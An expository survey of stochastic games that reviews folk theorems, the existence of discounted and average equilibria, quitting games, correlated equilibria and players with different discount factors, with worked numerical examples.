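If the players cannot see the state, there may be no way to choose one equilibrium payoff for each γ so that the payoffs converge as γ approaches 1. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* constructs a 13-state game in which the players see public signals and always know their current reward functions. For some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, the equilibrium payoffs are all the pairs in which both players get between 0.25 and 0.35, and for others, also arbitrarily close to 1, all the pairs in which both get between 0.65 and 0.75. These sets still fail to converge if the players can use public coin tosses or if the rewards change slightly.

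### Why irreversible moves are the obstacle

In the two examples with observed states, the players make irreversible moves, which weaken the threats and promises behind the folk theorems. Suppose that two players choose once in a Prisoner's Dilemma and then receive the resulting rewards forever. This is a stochastic game with one absorbing state for each outcome. Mutual defection is its only equilibrium at every γ, because neither player can punish a defector later. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, point out that any one-shot game can be the first stage of a stochastic game with an absorbing state.

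The problem also arises in applied work. *Catastrophe and Cooperation* (Heijnen and Dam, 2018) models climate agreements between countries that may trigger an irreversible catastrophe. In this game, no folk theorem guarantees that sufficiently patient countries can sustain the social optimum.

If players can always get back to every state, the starting state has only a temporary effect. The weight of any fixed number of stages tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the feasible payoffs and minmax levels become nearly the same from every state. A deviator then cannot escape punishment by moving the game to another state, and players can promise each other nearly the same future rewards in every state.

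### Three folk theorems

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved the first general result of this kind. Under the assumptions below, subgame-perfect equilibria can approximate every feasible long-run payoff vector strictly above the players' long-run minmax levels if γ is close enough to 1. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, sets out these assumptions. The players see all past actions and have a public lottery. The set of feasible long-run payoffs, including those reached by lottery, must be the same from every initial state, and so must each player's long-run minmax level. With n players, the feasible set must have n dimensions, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for games with one state.

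Fudenberg and Yamamoto drop the assumption that players see each other's actions. Players instead see the state and a public signal whose distribution depends on everyone's actions. The solution concept is perfect public equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on public information and form an equilibrium after every public history. Fudenberg and Yamamoto assume that the game is irreducible, which means that whatever any one player does, the others can move the game from any state to any other with positive probability, possibly over several stages. Irreducibility implies Dutta's two conditions on initial states.

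The signals must also be informative enough that a player's different actions lead to different signal distributions and that players can statistically tell one player's deviations from another's. These conditions need to hold only along some path of transitions between each pair of states. In an irreducible game, they hold for almost all signal distributions if, for every pair of players, the number of signals is at least their combined number of actions minus one.

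In the proof, the players follow a rule that depends only on the state until the game returns to its starting state. Rewards and punishments for the signals seen along the way come only after that return, through later play. Irreducibility ensures that the wait for this return is never too long.

One cannot simply prove a separate folk theorem for each state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give an example in which a single player chooses, every two stages, between a reward of 1 followed by 0 and a reward of 0 followed by 3. A player who looked only at rewards in the current state would take the 1, but waiting for the 3 is better whenever γ is above 1/3.

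Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, independently proved a folk theorem under weaker conditions on the signals. Players can draw inferences from the next state as well as from the signal. The paper also gives a method for computing the limit of the equilibrium payoffs when these conditions fail, provided the limit does not depend on the initial state and the computed set has a nonempty interior. Irreducible games meet the first requirement, as do games in which players take turns to move.

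| Result | Initial states | Dimension | Monitoring | Conclusion as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta | same feasible payoffs and minmax levels from every state | full | players see all actions | subgame-perfect equilibria approximate every feasible vector strictly above the minmax levels |
| Fudenberg and Yamamoto | no player can block moves between states | full | the signal identifies deviations along certain transitions | perfect public equilibrium payoffs converge to all feasible vectors at or above the minmax levels |
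| Hörner and colleagues | same feasible payoffs and minmax levels from every state | the limit set has an interior | the signal and the next state together identify deviations | as for Fudenberg and Yamamoto |

Hörner and colleagues also prove a result that allows absorbing states. If the computed set has a nonempty interior, it is the limit of the set of payoffs that are equilibrium payoffs from every initial state. This does not help with the seven-state game, because its absorbing states give different payoffs, so no payoff is an equilibrium payoff from every initial state.

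If players cannot see the state, their initial belief about it takes the place of the initial state. *Stochastic Games with Hidden States* (Yamamoto, 2014) gives a condition under which patient players' feasible payoffs and minmax levels do not depend on that belief, and proves a folk theorem for players who have a public lottery.

Dutta's conditions are not enough for long finite games. Marlats constructs a two-state game that satisfies them and in which (4, 2.5) is feasible and above the minmax levels. But when play starts in the better state, the players repeat a one-shot equilibrium worth (3, 2) at every stage except possibly the last, so the average payoffs tend to (3, 2) as the game gets longer. In another of Marlats's games, every state is a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the players can cooperate at nearly every stage of a long finite game. A defection leaves them in a state where mutual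 defection pays 1 per stage instead of 2, and this threat still deters defection near the end.

### A game in which players can always return

*Recursive methods in Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Takahashi and colleagues, 2010) illustrates its results with a two-state game. In each state only one player, the mover, has a choice to make. The mover is player 1 in state 1 and player 2 in state 2.

| Mover's action | Mover's reward | Other player's reward | Probability that the state changes |
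|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Give | 0 | 3 | 1/3 |

Each player's minmax level is 1 at every γ. A player who always keeps gets at least 1 at every stage, and cannot get more if the other player also keeps.

Keeping gives the mover a higher reward now and a better chance of reaching the other player's state, where rewards are at least as high. Therefore, both players always keep in a stationary equilibrium, and the payoff is (1, 1) for every γ.

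History-dependent strategies allow more. If both players always give, each state occurs half the time and the average payoff is (3/2, 3/2). The discounted scores depend on where play starts. Let V be the mover's score and W the other player's:

V = γ(2V/3 + W/3)

W = 3(1 − γ) + γ(2W/3 + V/3)

Adding the equations gives V + W = 3, and solving them gives V = 3γ/(3 − γ).

| γ | Mover's score | Other player's score |
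|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.286 | 1.714 |
| 0.99 | 1.478 | 1.522 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the players can see each other's actions and both keep forever once anyone has kept. A mover who keeps scores 1, so giving is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if 3γ/(3 − γ) ≥ 1, which means γ ≥ 3/4. A mover who gives forgoes 1 now in return for gifts from the other player later, after the state has changed.

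If the state could never change, player 1 would be the mover forever in a game that started in state 1. Player 2 could never return a gift, so player 1 would always keep and (1, 1) would be the only equilibrium payoff at every γ.

The folk theorem describes all the payoffs that patient players can reach. The long-run feasible payoffs form a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (3/2, 3/2), (1/3, 7/3) and (7/3, 1/3). The last two corners arise when one player always gives and the other always keeps. For example, if only player 1 gives, play spends two thirds of the time in state 1, so player 2's average is (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 1 = 7/3. Removing the payoffs below the minmax levels leaves a smaller quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (13/7, 1), (3/2, 3/2) and (1, 13/7). The equilibrium payoffs converge to this set from either starting state.

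The limit is the same even if the players see only the state and not the actions. The state changes sooner on average when the mover keeps, so the sequence of states is evidence of what the mover did. Player 1 will give only if later play rewards player 1 when the game stays in state 1. Hörner and colleagues' theorem shows that suitable equilibria exist, but they say they do not know how to construct the strategies. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem does not cover this version because it requires signals that are separate from the state. If keeping and giving were equally likely to change the state, the states would reveal nothing about the actions, and the only equilibrium payoff would again be (1, 1).

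### When γ rises because the stages get shorter

In these folk theorems, γ approaches 1 while the transition probabilities stay the same. The time the players need to reach another state therefore becomes negligible relative to their horizon, as *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* points out. But γ can also be close to 1 because the stages are short. If each stage is a month instead of a year, less interest accrues per stage and γ is closer to 1, but the state is also less likely to change within a stage.

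*A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) studies games in which the stages shrink while the interest rate and the rate of state changes per unit of time stay fixed. Equilibrium payoffs then typically depend on the initial state even in the limit. Suppose that in the giving game the state changes with probability 1 − γ after either action, and that both players always give. As γ approaches 1, the first mover's score tends to 1 and the other player's to 2, instead of 3/2 each. Pęski and Wiseman prove a folk theorem for this setting, defining feasible payoffs and minmax levels to allow for the lasting effect of the initial state.

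### Games that restart

Restarting the game is another way to undo irreversible moves. In Munoz de Cote and Littman's model, play returns to the initial state whenever a round ends. Players discount rewards within each round and average the resulting totals across rounds.

An absorbing state now lasts only until the round ends, so players can respond to a deviation in the next round. Each round acts as one stage of an ordinary repeated game, in which an action is a complete strategy for the round. The folk theorem for average rewards therefore applies at every γ below 1, where γ is the probability that a round continues after each step, not a measure of how much the players care about later rounds.

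Restarting the seven-state game removes the need for a whole number N with γᴺ = 1/2. Suppose both players go on to state 3 in every round, wait there until the round ends in odd rounds, and switch at once in even rounds. In normalised terms, player 1 scores 1/2 + γ²/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 − γ²/2 in even rounds, and player 2's scores are the reverse, so both average 1/2. If player 1 deviates, player 2 exits in state 2 in all later rounds, which holds player 1 to an average of 1/2. If player 2 deviates, player 1 exits in state 1 in all later rounds, and player 2 averages 0. Neither gains by deviating, so (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium payoff for every γ between 0 and 1.

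Munoz de Cote and Littman use the folk theorem to compute an approximate equilibrium for two players. Their algorithm first solves two zero-sum games to find each player's minmax level and the strategy the other player can use as a threat. It then looks for the feasible payoff that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over these levels. Maximising a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with fixed weights, is a one-player decision problem. The algorithm solves a series of these problems, adjusting the weights each time so that the area left to search at least halves. In general the players alternate between two strategy pairs in the right proportion, and the threats deter deviations. If there is no gain to share, each plays the defensive strategy that secures their minmax level. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game, the largest reward, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ).

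Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the algorithm with γ = 0.95 on small grid games in which players lose 1 per step and gain 100 for reaching a goal. One grid resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. It has a shared goal in the centre, which both players can reach quickly, and a private goal for each player further away. If both head for the centre, each expects 46.5 per round. The algorithm found an equilibrium that gives each player 88.8. One player waits beside the shared goal until the other is about to reach their private goal, so that both score, and they swap roles in the next round.

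## Does an equilibrium always exist under each criterion?

Under the discounted criterion, with γ below 1, every finite stochastic game has a stationary equilibrium. Under the average criterion, some games have only ε-equilibria. Every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium for each ε above 0, but nobody knows whether every game with three or more players does.

### Why discounted equilibria always exist

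Neyman credits the discounted result to Fink and Takahashi, who proved it independently in 1964. It holds for any number of players. The proof finds a stationary profile in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others:

1. Start from any stationary profile. If the others follow it, each player faces a Markov decision process. The player's best score from each state is the only solution of a recursion like Shapley's.
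2. In each state, one or more actions attain the best score. Every lottery over these actions is also a best reply, so the set of best replies is convex.
3. A small change in the others' strategies changes the best scores only slightly. If a sequence of profiles converges and the best replies to them converge too, the limit of the best replies is therefore a best reply to the limiting profile.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile in which everyone plays a best reply. History-dependent deviations do no better, because a player in a Markov decision process always has a stationary best reply.

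Step 3 fails at γ = 1. Thuijsman gives a formula that shows why in games where all states but one are absorbing. Under a stationary profile, let r be the expected reward per stage before absorption, q the probability of absorption at each stage, and a the expected reward after absorption. The normalised score is

((1 − γ)r + γqa)/(1 − γ + γq)

For γ below 1, the score changes continuously with q. At γ = 1, it equals a for every positive q but r when q is 0. With r = 1 and a = 0, reducing q from 0.0001 to 0 raises the score from 0.990 to 1 at γ = 0.99, and from 0 to 1 at γ = 1.

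Best replies can also be discontinuous. In the Big Match, player 2 should always choose Left if player 1 stops with any positive probability, but always Right if player 1 never stops.

In irreducible games, where play can get from any state to any other under every stationary profile, the average reward changes continuously with the strategies, so the jump cannot occur. A limit of stationary discounted equilibria is therefore a stationary equilibrium under the average reward.

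Other games may have no exact equilibrium of any kind. The Big Match has none under the average criterion because player 1 has no optimal strategy. A general existence theorem can therefore hold only for ε-equilibria.

### A game that needs a threat

Stationary strategies may not be enough even for an ε-equilibrium. Thuijsman gives an example with perfect information, meaning that at most one player has a choice in each state. In this example, both players get 0 in states 1 and 2.

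| State | Choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 plays Top | state 4 |
| 1 | player 1 plays Bottom | state 2 or state 3, each with probability 1/2 |
| 2 | player 2 plays Left | state 1 |
| 2 | player 2 plays Right | state 2 again |
| 3 | none | 3, −1 forever |
| 4 | none | 2, 1 forever |

Suppose player 2 plays Left with positive probability. Play then keeps returning from state 2 to state 1, so player 1 can get 3 by always playing Bottom. To get within ε of 3, player 1 must play Top with probability at most ε/(2 − ε). But then player 2 gets close to −1 if they ever leave state 2 and 0 if they stay, so they prefer to stay.

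Now suppose player 2 never plays Left. Player 1 gets 2 from Top and only 3/2 from Bottom, so player 1 must play Bottom with probability at most 2ε. But then player 2 can get nearly 1 by leaving state 2. So if ε is small, no stationary profile is an ε-equilibrium from both starting states. Each starting state does have its own stationary equilibrium, in which player 2 always plays Right and player 1 plays Top if the game starts in state 1 and Bottom if it starts in state 2.

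Under discounting, a single stationary equilibrium works from both states. If γ is above about 0.71, player 1 plays Top with probability 1/3 and player 2 plays Left with probability

(1 − γ)/(γ(2γ − 1))

which is 0.14 at γ = 0.9 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99. Player 1 scores 2γ from state 1 with either action. As γ approaches 1, the probability of Left tends to 0 and player 1's score tends to 2. But if player 2 never plays Left, player 1's strategy has an average of only 5/3, and player 1 would switch to Top.

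Under the average criterion, a threat by player 2 produces an equilibrium. Player 1 always plays Top. Player 2 plays Left until player 1 plays Bottom, and Right forever afterwards. From either state, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If player 1 plays Bottom, play reaches state 3 with probability 1/2, which gives player 1 a reward of 3, and otherwise gets stuck in state 2, which gives 0. The expected reward is 3/2, less than the 2 from always playing Top. Player 2 already gets the highest reward available, so neither player gains by deviating and this is an exact equilibrium.

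However, the threat is not subgame-perfect. To carry it out, player 2 must stay in state 2 and receive 0, even though returning to state 1 would lead to a reward of 1 given player 1's strategy.

According to Thuijsman, the same kind of construction gives an exact average equilibrium in every finite game with perfect information, for any number of players.

### From discounted equilibria to average ones

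Vrieze and Thuijsman (1989) proved that every two-player game with a single non-absorbing state has average ε-equilibria. Thuijsman's slightly modified proof starts with stationary discounted equilibria for a sequence of discount factors approaching 1, chosen so that the strategies converge to x and y and the players' scores converge to V₁ and V₂. Neither V₁ nor V₂ is below that player's minmax level for the average, because no discounted equilibrium gives a player less than the discounted minmax level.

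If the average rewards under x and y are at least V₁ and V₂, the players use these strategies and add threats of punishment. No deviation that leads to absorption gives player 1 more than V₁ or player 2 more than V₂, because the score does not jump there and the deviation was not profitable under discounting. A deviation that keeps play going could be profitable, but the other player can detect it by watching for actions that should never be used and for actions that occur too often. That player then holds the deviator to the minmax level.

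Otherwise, at least one player, say player 2, gets less than the limit of their discounted scores. Thuijsman shows that play then continues forever under x and y. In the discounted equilibria, however, player 1 gives a positive total probability, which tends to 0, to actions that can lead to absorption.

Let x* be the lottery over these actions alone, with their limiting relative probabilities. Player 1 was indifferent between the actions, so x* against y gives player 1 exactly V₁. Player 2's limit V₂ is a weighted average of player 2's payoffs under x and x*. Since x gives less than V₂, x* must give at least V₂.

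To solve this, player 1 uses x at most stages and x* with a small fixed probability, which no longer depends on γ. Play then ends with probability 1, and player 1 gets V₁ while player 2 gets at least V₂. Player 1 might avoid x* if it prefers the rewards before absorption, so player 2 punishes player 1 if play has not ended by some late stage.

In Sorin's game, the discounted payoffs are always (1/2, 2/3), but the limiting strategies give player 2 only 1/2. When player 2 mixes evenly, stopping gives them an expected reward of 1, so the construction leads to (1/2, 1), one end of Sorin's segment.

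Suppose player 1 stops with probability 10⁻⁶ per stage, so the probability of having stopped by stage 10,000 is about 1%. When player 1 stops, one of player 2's actions gives player 2 a reward of 2 and the other gives 0, so player 1 tracks how often player 2 chooses the first action. If player 2 mixes evenly, that action's share of the first 10,000 stages has a standard deviation of 0.005. Player 1 can therefore punish whenever the share exceeds 0.52 from stage 10,000 onwards, and will rarely punish player 2 for mixing evenly. If player 2 stays just within the limit, player 2 is using that action with probability about 0.52 when player 1 stops, and gets an expected reward of about 1.04 instead of 1.

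### Vieille's theorem for two players

When a game has several non-absorbing states, the players may pass through many of them before absorption, and their incentives can differ in each. We can still use discounted equilibria to show that every two-player game has an average ε-equilibrium from at least some starting states. The limits of the discounted equilibrium strategies have an ergodic class in which both players' average rewards are at least the limits of their discounted scores. The players can stay in this class and threaten to punish deviations.

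Vieille proved in 2000 that ε-equilibria exist from all starting states at once. Simon (2011), in *A Proof of the Vieille result using a kind of discount factor*, describes the two parts of the proof. Vieille first shows that it is enough to consider games with three properties:

- both players get 0 until play reaches an absorbing state
- one of the players gets a positive reward in every absorbing state
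- that player can force play towards absorption.

In the second part, Vieille proves that all such games have ε-equilibria.

The players use almost stationary strategies, and each checks how often the other chooses each action. Vieille works out what each player can secure using zero-sum games in which that player maximises their own payoff and the other minimises it. The Mertens–Neyman theorem provides strategies for these games, and Vieille bases part of the construction on their stationary limit as the tolerance shrinks.

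*Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (Flesch and Solan, 2022) extends the theorem to every bounded, measurable payoff that does not change when one removes stages from the beginning of play. Unlike discounted scores, the average meets this condition, whether one uses the lower or the upper limit, so existence does not depend on which limit one uses.

Simon proves the second part differently, by penalising only returns to the state where the player is choosing and dropping the penalty for actions that are likely enough to lead away from that state for good. Ordinary discounting penalises every stage before absorption, including time spent in states far from that one.

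Suppose the players' behaviour depends only on which of n situations they are in, and let M be the largest difference between two payoffs. Simon also shows that if no player can gain more than ε³/(nM) by deviating at one stage, suitable checks and punishments turn the strategy profile into an ε-equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, n = 10 and M = 1, this bound is 0.0001.

### Three players who take turns

In 1997, Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze found a three-player game that has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε, and in which threats do not help. Each player continues or quits at every stage. Everyone gets 0 until someone quits, and the rewards are then fixed forever.

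| Who quits | Rewards of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| player 1 alone | 1, 3, 0 |
| player 2 alone | 0, 1, 3 |
| player 3 alone | 3, 0, 1 |
| players 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| players 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| players 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 |

The game looks the same to each player, with player 1 following player 3 in the circle. We can rule out stationary equilibria by counting the players who ever quit:

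- If nobody quits, any player can get 1 instead of 0 by quitting.
- If only player 1 quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting.
- If only players 1 and 2 quit, player 1 can secure 1 by quitting at once, and waiting risks getting 0. But if player 1 quits at once, player 2 should wait and get 3.
- If all three quit with positive probability, player 1 has a reason to wait for player 3, whose quitting pays player 1 3, and a reason to act before player 2, whose quitting pays 0. Player 1 is willing to quit only if player 2 quits with a higher probability than player 3. By symmetry, player 3's probability must be higher than player 1's, and player 1's higher than player 2's, which is impossible.

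The players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns to quit with probability 1/2. Player 1's turns are at stages 1, 4, 7 and so on, player 2's at stages 2, 5, 8 and so on, and player 3's at stages 3, 6, 9 and so on. Each player continues at all other stages. The payoffs are (1, 2, 1) before player 1's turn, (1, 1, 2) before player 2's and (2, 1, 1) before player 3's.

On player 1's turn, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 by continuing. Player 2 expects 2 by waiting but 1/2 by quitting on the same turn. Player 3 gets 1 either way. Nobody can gain by deviating repeatedly either, since the other two players end the game with probability 1. The profile is therefore an exact equilibrium. Every average equilibrium of this game is cyclic.

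The discounted game does have a stationary equilibrium, in which all three players quit with the same small probability. At γ = 0.99 this probability is 0.0096 and each player scores 0.990. If they used these strategies under the average criterion, each would get about 4/3. But a player who never quit would get about 1.5, because one of the others would eventually quit, giving that player 0 or 3 with equal probability.

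In a two-player game, a threat could deter such a deviation, as in Vrieze and Thuijsman's proof. Here, until the game ends, the players see only that everybody has continued, so the others cannot tell a player who never quits from one whose lottery has not yet selected quitting. They will probably end the game themselves before the delay becomes suspicious.

In 1999 Solan proved that every three-player game with a single non-absorbing state has average ε-equilibria. In these ε-equilibria, the planned path of play is periodic, as in the cyclic game. But *The Dynamics of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence and n-Player Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) shows that a small change in the rewards can rule out exact equilibria. When two players quit together, one gets 1 and the other gets 0. The change adds a small bonus b to the reward of 1.

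In the cyclic profile, player 3 can now gain b/2 by quitting on player 1's turn, since player 1 quits at the same stage with probability 1/2. The players can reduce this gain by making each turn longer. If a turn lasts 10 stages and the player whose turn it is quits with probability 0.067 at each stage, the total probability of quitting is still 1/2 but the gain falls to 0.067b. The gain stays above 0 however long the turns are. Solan proves that, for small b, the modified game has no exact equilibrium, and that the period of a periodic ε-equilibrium must grow without limit as ε tends to 0.

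Solan and Vieille found a four-player game in which one cannot construct an average equilibrium from stationary equilibria of a sequence of approximating games. They developed another method for quitting games, where each player can only continue or quit, as in the cyclic game. It treats each stage as a one-shot game whose payoff, if everyone continues, is the payoff expected from the next stage. The aim is to find a cycle of payoffs, like the three vectors above, with a positive probability that someone quits during the cycle. The method works for a class of quitting games with any number of players.

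### A mediator who sends signals

Solan and Vieille proved in *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2002) that every finite game, with any number of players, has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a mediator can coordinate the players. The mediator sends each player a private signal at every stage. The signals may depend on earlier signals but not on the states or actions, so the mediator does not need to watch the game.

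The cyclic game shows how such signals help. At the first stage, the mediator picks one of the three players at random and privately tells that player to quit. At the second stage, the mediator tells everyone who was picked. If play is still going on, the other two know that this player disobeyed.

The other players can then limit the disobedient player's expected payoff to 1/2. For example, if player 1 disobeyed, player 2 quits with certainty and player 3 quits with probability 1/2, so player 1 expects 1/2 from either action, compared with 1 from obeying. A player who receives no instruction expects 3/2 from continuing and 1/2 from quitting. Everyone therefore follows the mediator, and each player's expected payoff at the start is 4/3.

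Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, proves that letting the players talk to each other or to the mediator adds no equilibrium payoffs. Solan and Vieille show that in games where every player gets 0 until absorption and a positive reward afterwards, the mediator can draw the signals from the same distribution at every stage, without using past signals.

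### What remains open

Without a mediator, Neyman (July 2026) lists the existence of uniform equilibrium payoffs in all finite games as an open problem. For more than two players, the known cases include:

| Finite games | What exists under the average criterion |
|---|---|
| irreducible games | exact stationary equilibria |
| perfect information | exact equilibria, supported by threats |
| three players, one non-absorbing state | ε-equilibria with a periodic path |
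| two teams whose members have identical payoffs, one non-absorbing state | ε-equilibria with a path of period 1 or 2 |

Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, add another class. These games have one non-absorbing state, which pays everyone 0, and all rewards after absorption are positive. The games must also satisfy a condition on the action profiles under which play is certain to continue. Linking those that differ in only one player's action divides them into connected groups, and no group may be rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of the actions that appear in it.

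For example, suppose two players each choose A or B, and play continues unless both choose B. The three continuing profiles form one connected group, but the group lacks (B, B), so it is not rectangular. Every such group contains a profile from which two or more players could end the game by changing their actions together, though no smaller set of them could. Quitting games do not meet the condition, because play continues under only one profile, in which everyone continues, and a single profile is always rectangular.

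Stopping games generalise quitting games by letting the rewards for stopping change over time and depend on random events that the players observe. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, prove that ε-equilibria exist for any number of players if the events still to come always contain enough randomness to act as a public lottery. For example, a new fair coin toss that everyone sees at each stage is enough. The condition fails if the coins land heads with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because then there is a 29% chance that no coin ever lands heads.

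Solan and Solan had proved existence in quitting games using a signal that everyone sees at each stage. The new proof replaces this signal with the public events, and the players read their instructions from blocks of these events. For three players, Simon and colleagues need no such condition, because the players can take turns as in the cyclic game. Simon and colleagues do not know whether the condition is necessary with more than three players.

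Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of finding equilibria in *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games*. They adapt a recursive method from repeated games to characterise some of the subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium payoffs in quitting games.

There are also reasons to suspect that an equilibrium may not always exist. In continuous time, some three-player stopping games have no ε-equilibrium for small ε, even when rewards do not change over time. In 2011, Simon suspected that a counterexample exists among two-player games with infinitely many states, and suggested that adding players might create the same difficulties in a finite game.

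## What if players discount differently, or do not know exactly how patient they are?

The formula that covers both criteria applies to each player separately, so players can have different discount factors, including 1 for some of them. Different discount factors enlarge the set of achievable payoffs, because players can trade rewards across time.

Suppose two players share one unit of reward per stage, and player 1 has γ = 0.5 while player 2 has γ = 0.99. If player 1 takes the unit for the first four stages and player 2 takes it at every later stage, player 1 scores 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 and player 2 scores 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. The scores add up to about 1.9, although only 1 is available at any stage. If the players had equal discount factors below 1, their scores would add up to 1 however they divided the units.

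The sum is largest when each unit goes to the player who gives that stage the larger normalised weight. Player 1's weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, while player 2's start at 0.01 and fall slowly. Player 1's weight is larger for the first six stages, so player 1 gets those units and player 2 gets the rest, which gives them scores of 0.984 and 0.941 respectively.

If player 2 has γ = 1 instead, player 1 can take the first N units, for any N, without lowering player 2's average. Player 1 then scores 1 − 0.5ᴺ and player 2 scores 1. These scores approach (1, 1) as N grows but never reach it, because player 1 scores 1 only by taking every unit.

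### Which trades can an equilibrium support?

*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that in two-player games with one state, many trades that give both players more than their minmax payoffs cannot be part of an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Let γ₁ = γ₂², so that player 1 is less patient than player 2 even when both factors are close to 1. Player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates until the remaining stages have half of player 2's total weight and a quarter of player 1's. From then on, player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects.

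Player 1 scores 5 × 3/4 = 3.75 and player 2 scores 5 × 1/2 = 2.5. With equal discount factors, player 2 could get at most 1.875 if player 1 got 3.75. Both scores exceed the minmax level of 1, but after the swap player 1 gets 0 forever and could get at least 1 per stage by defecting. No equilibrium can support this plan, because each player must expect a score of at least the minmax level both at the start and from every later stage onward.

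A smaller trade does work, in which the players mix in enough mutual cooperation after the first phase to give player 1 slightly more than 1 per stage. Their scores are then close to 4 and 2.17, which is more than players with equal discount factors could reach. Player 2 accepts 0 per stage in the first phase because the later rewards make up for it. If both players are patient enough, the threat of permanent mutual defection deters deviations.

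Lehrer and Pauzner characterise the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs for two players. According to *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023), Sugaya later proved a folk theorem for any number of players that also covers games where they see only public signals of each other's actions.

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people make such trades. Their 204 participants played a game in which two outcomes pay 6 to one player and 1 to the other, and any failure to coordinate pays 0 to both. Both coordinated outcomes are one-shot equilibria, so any fixed schedule of them is an equilibrium for every pair of discount factors. To set the discount factors, the experimenters gave each player a separate probability that their rewards would keep counting after each round.

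With factors of 0.3 and 0.9, the sum of the scores is largest if the impatient player gets the 6 for two rounds and the patient player gets it afterwards. The normalised scores are then 5.55 and 5.05. Nearly all of these games followed this pattern, with the switch after two or three rounds. With factors of 0.3 and 0.4, players most often alternated, but the less patient player nearly always went first. Pairs could chat before each game, so the experiment does not show whether people would find these trades without talking.

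### When one player averages and the other discounts

In *Average-discounted equilibria in stochastic games*, Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1999) prove that every two-player stochastic game of this kind with finitely many states and actions has a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0.

Some ε-equilibria also resemble the trades above. At γ = 0.9, all stages after the first 100 have a combined weight of less than 0.00003, so the discounting player hardly cares about them. Both players can therefore cooperate from some late stage onwards to give the averaging player the highest feasible reward.

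Exact equilibria need not exist, even in history-dependent strategies. We can see this in the Big Match when player 1, who can stop the game, has γ = 0.9 and player 2 wants a low long-run average. If player 2 always chooses Left and player 1 stops with probability 0.001 at each stage, player 1 receives 1 per stage for about 1,000 stages and has a discounted score of 0.990. Play eventually stops and the reward is 0 from then on, so the long-run average is 0. Player 2 cannot do better, and player 1 can gain only 0.01 by never stopping. Both players get almost their best possible scores, although their rewards are opposed at every stage.

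The argument against an exact equilibrium starts from the fact that player 1 can secure a discounted score of 1/2 from any stage before play stops. In an exact equilibrium, player 1 therefore stops only if stopping is worth at least 1/2, so the expected score from every stage onwards is at least 1/2. Over a long stretch of stages, the mean of these scores approaches the mean reward, so the average reward must also be at least 1/2.

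But player 2 can always push the average below 1/2. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can choose Right forever. Otherwise, player 2 can steer play to the first stage where player 1 might stop, choose Left there, and mix evenly afterwards.

If player 1 instead averages and player 2 discounts, the optimal stationary strategies of the discounted Big Match form an exact equilibrium.

### One exact equilibrium for all patient players

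If players know only that each other's discount factors are high, they may want a strategy profile that is an exact equilibrium at every γ above some threshold below 1. Singh and Hemachandra (2018), in *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games*, call this a Blackwell–Nash equilibrium. It extends Blackwell optimality from one player to several.

Such a profile is still an equilibrium if the players' discount factors differ, as long as all are above the threshold. When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's gain from deviating depends only on that player's own γ.

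| Type of game | Blackwell–Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One player | always exists (a Blackwell-optimal policy) |
| One state | always exists (a one-shot equilibrium at every stage) |
| Two-player zero-sum, perfect information | always exists in stationary, non-random strategies |
| Two players, only player 2 affects the state, player 1's reward is additive | always exists in stationary, non-random strategies |
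| Two players, only player 2 affects the state, other rewards | may not exist in stationary strategies |
| The Big Match | does not exist |

Player 1's reward is additive if it is the sum of a part that depends on player 1's action and a part that depends on player 2's. Player 1 then has a best action in each state, regardless of what player 2 does or what γ is. If player 1 always uses these actions, player 2 faces a one-player problem, which has a Blackwell-optimal policy.

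Singh and Hemachandra show what can go wrong without this condition in a game with two states. In state 1, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Stay or Move:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 9 | 6, 3 |
| Bottom | 5, 4 | 4, 5 |

Move leads to state 2, which pays 6 to player 1 and 7 to player 2 for one stage before play returns to state 1. For each γ there is only one stationary equilibrium. Player 2 chooses Stay with probability 2/3, and player 1 chooses Top with probability

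(1 + 3γ)/(7 + 5γ)

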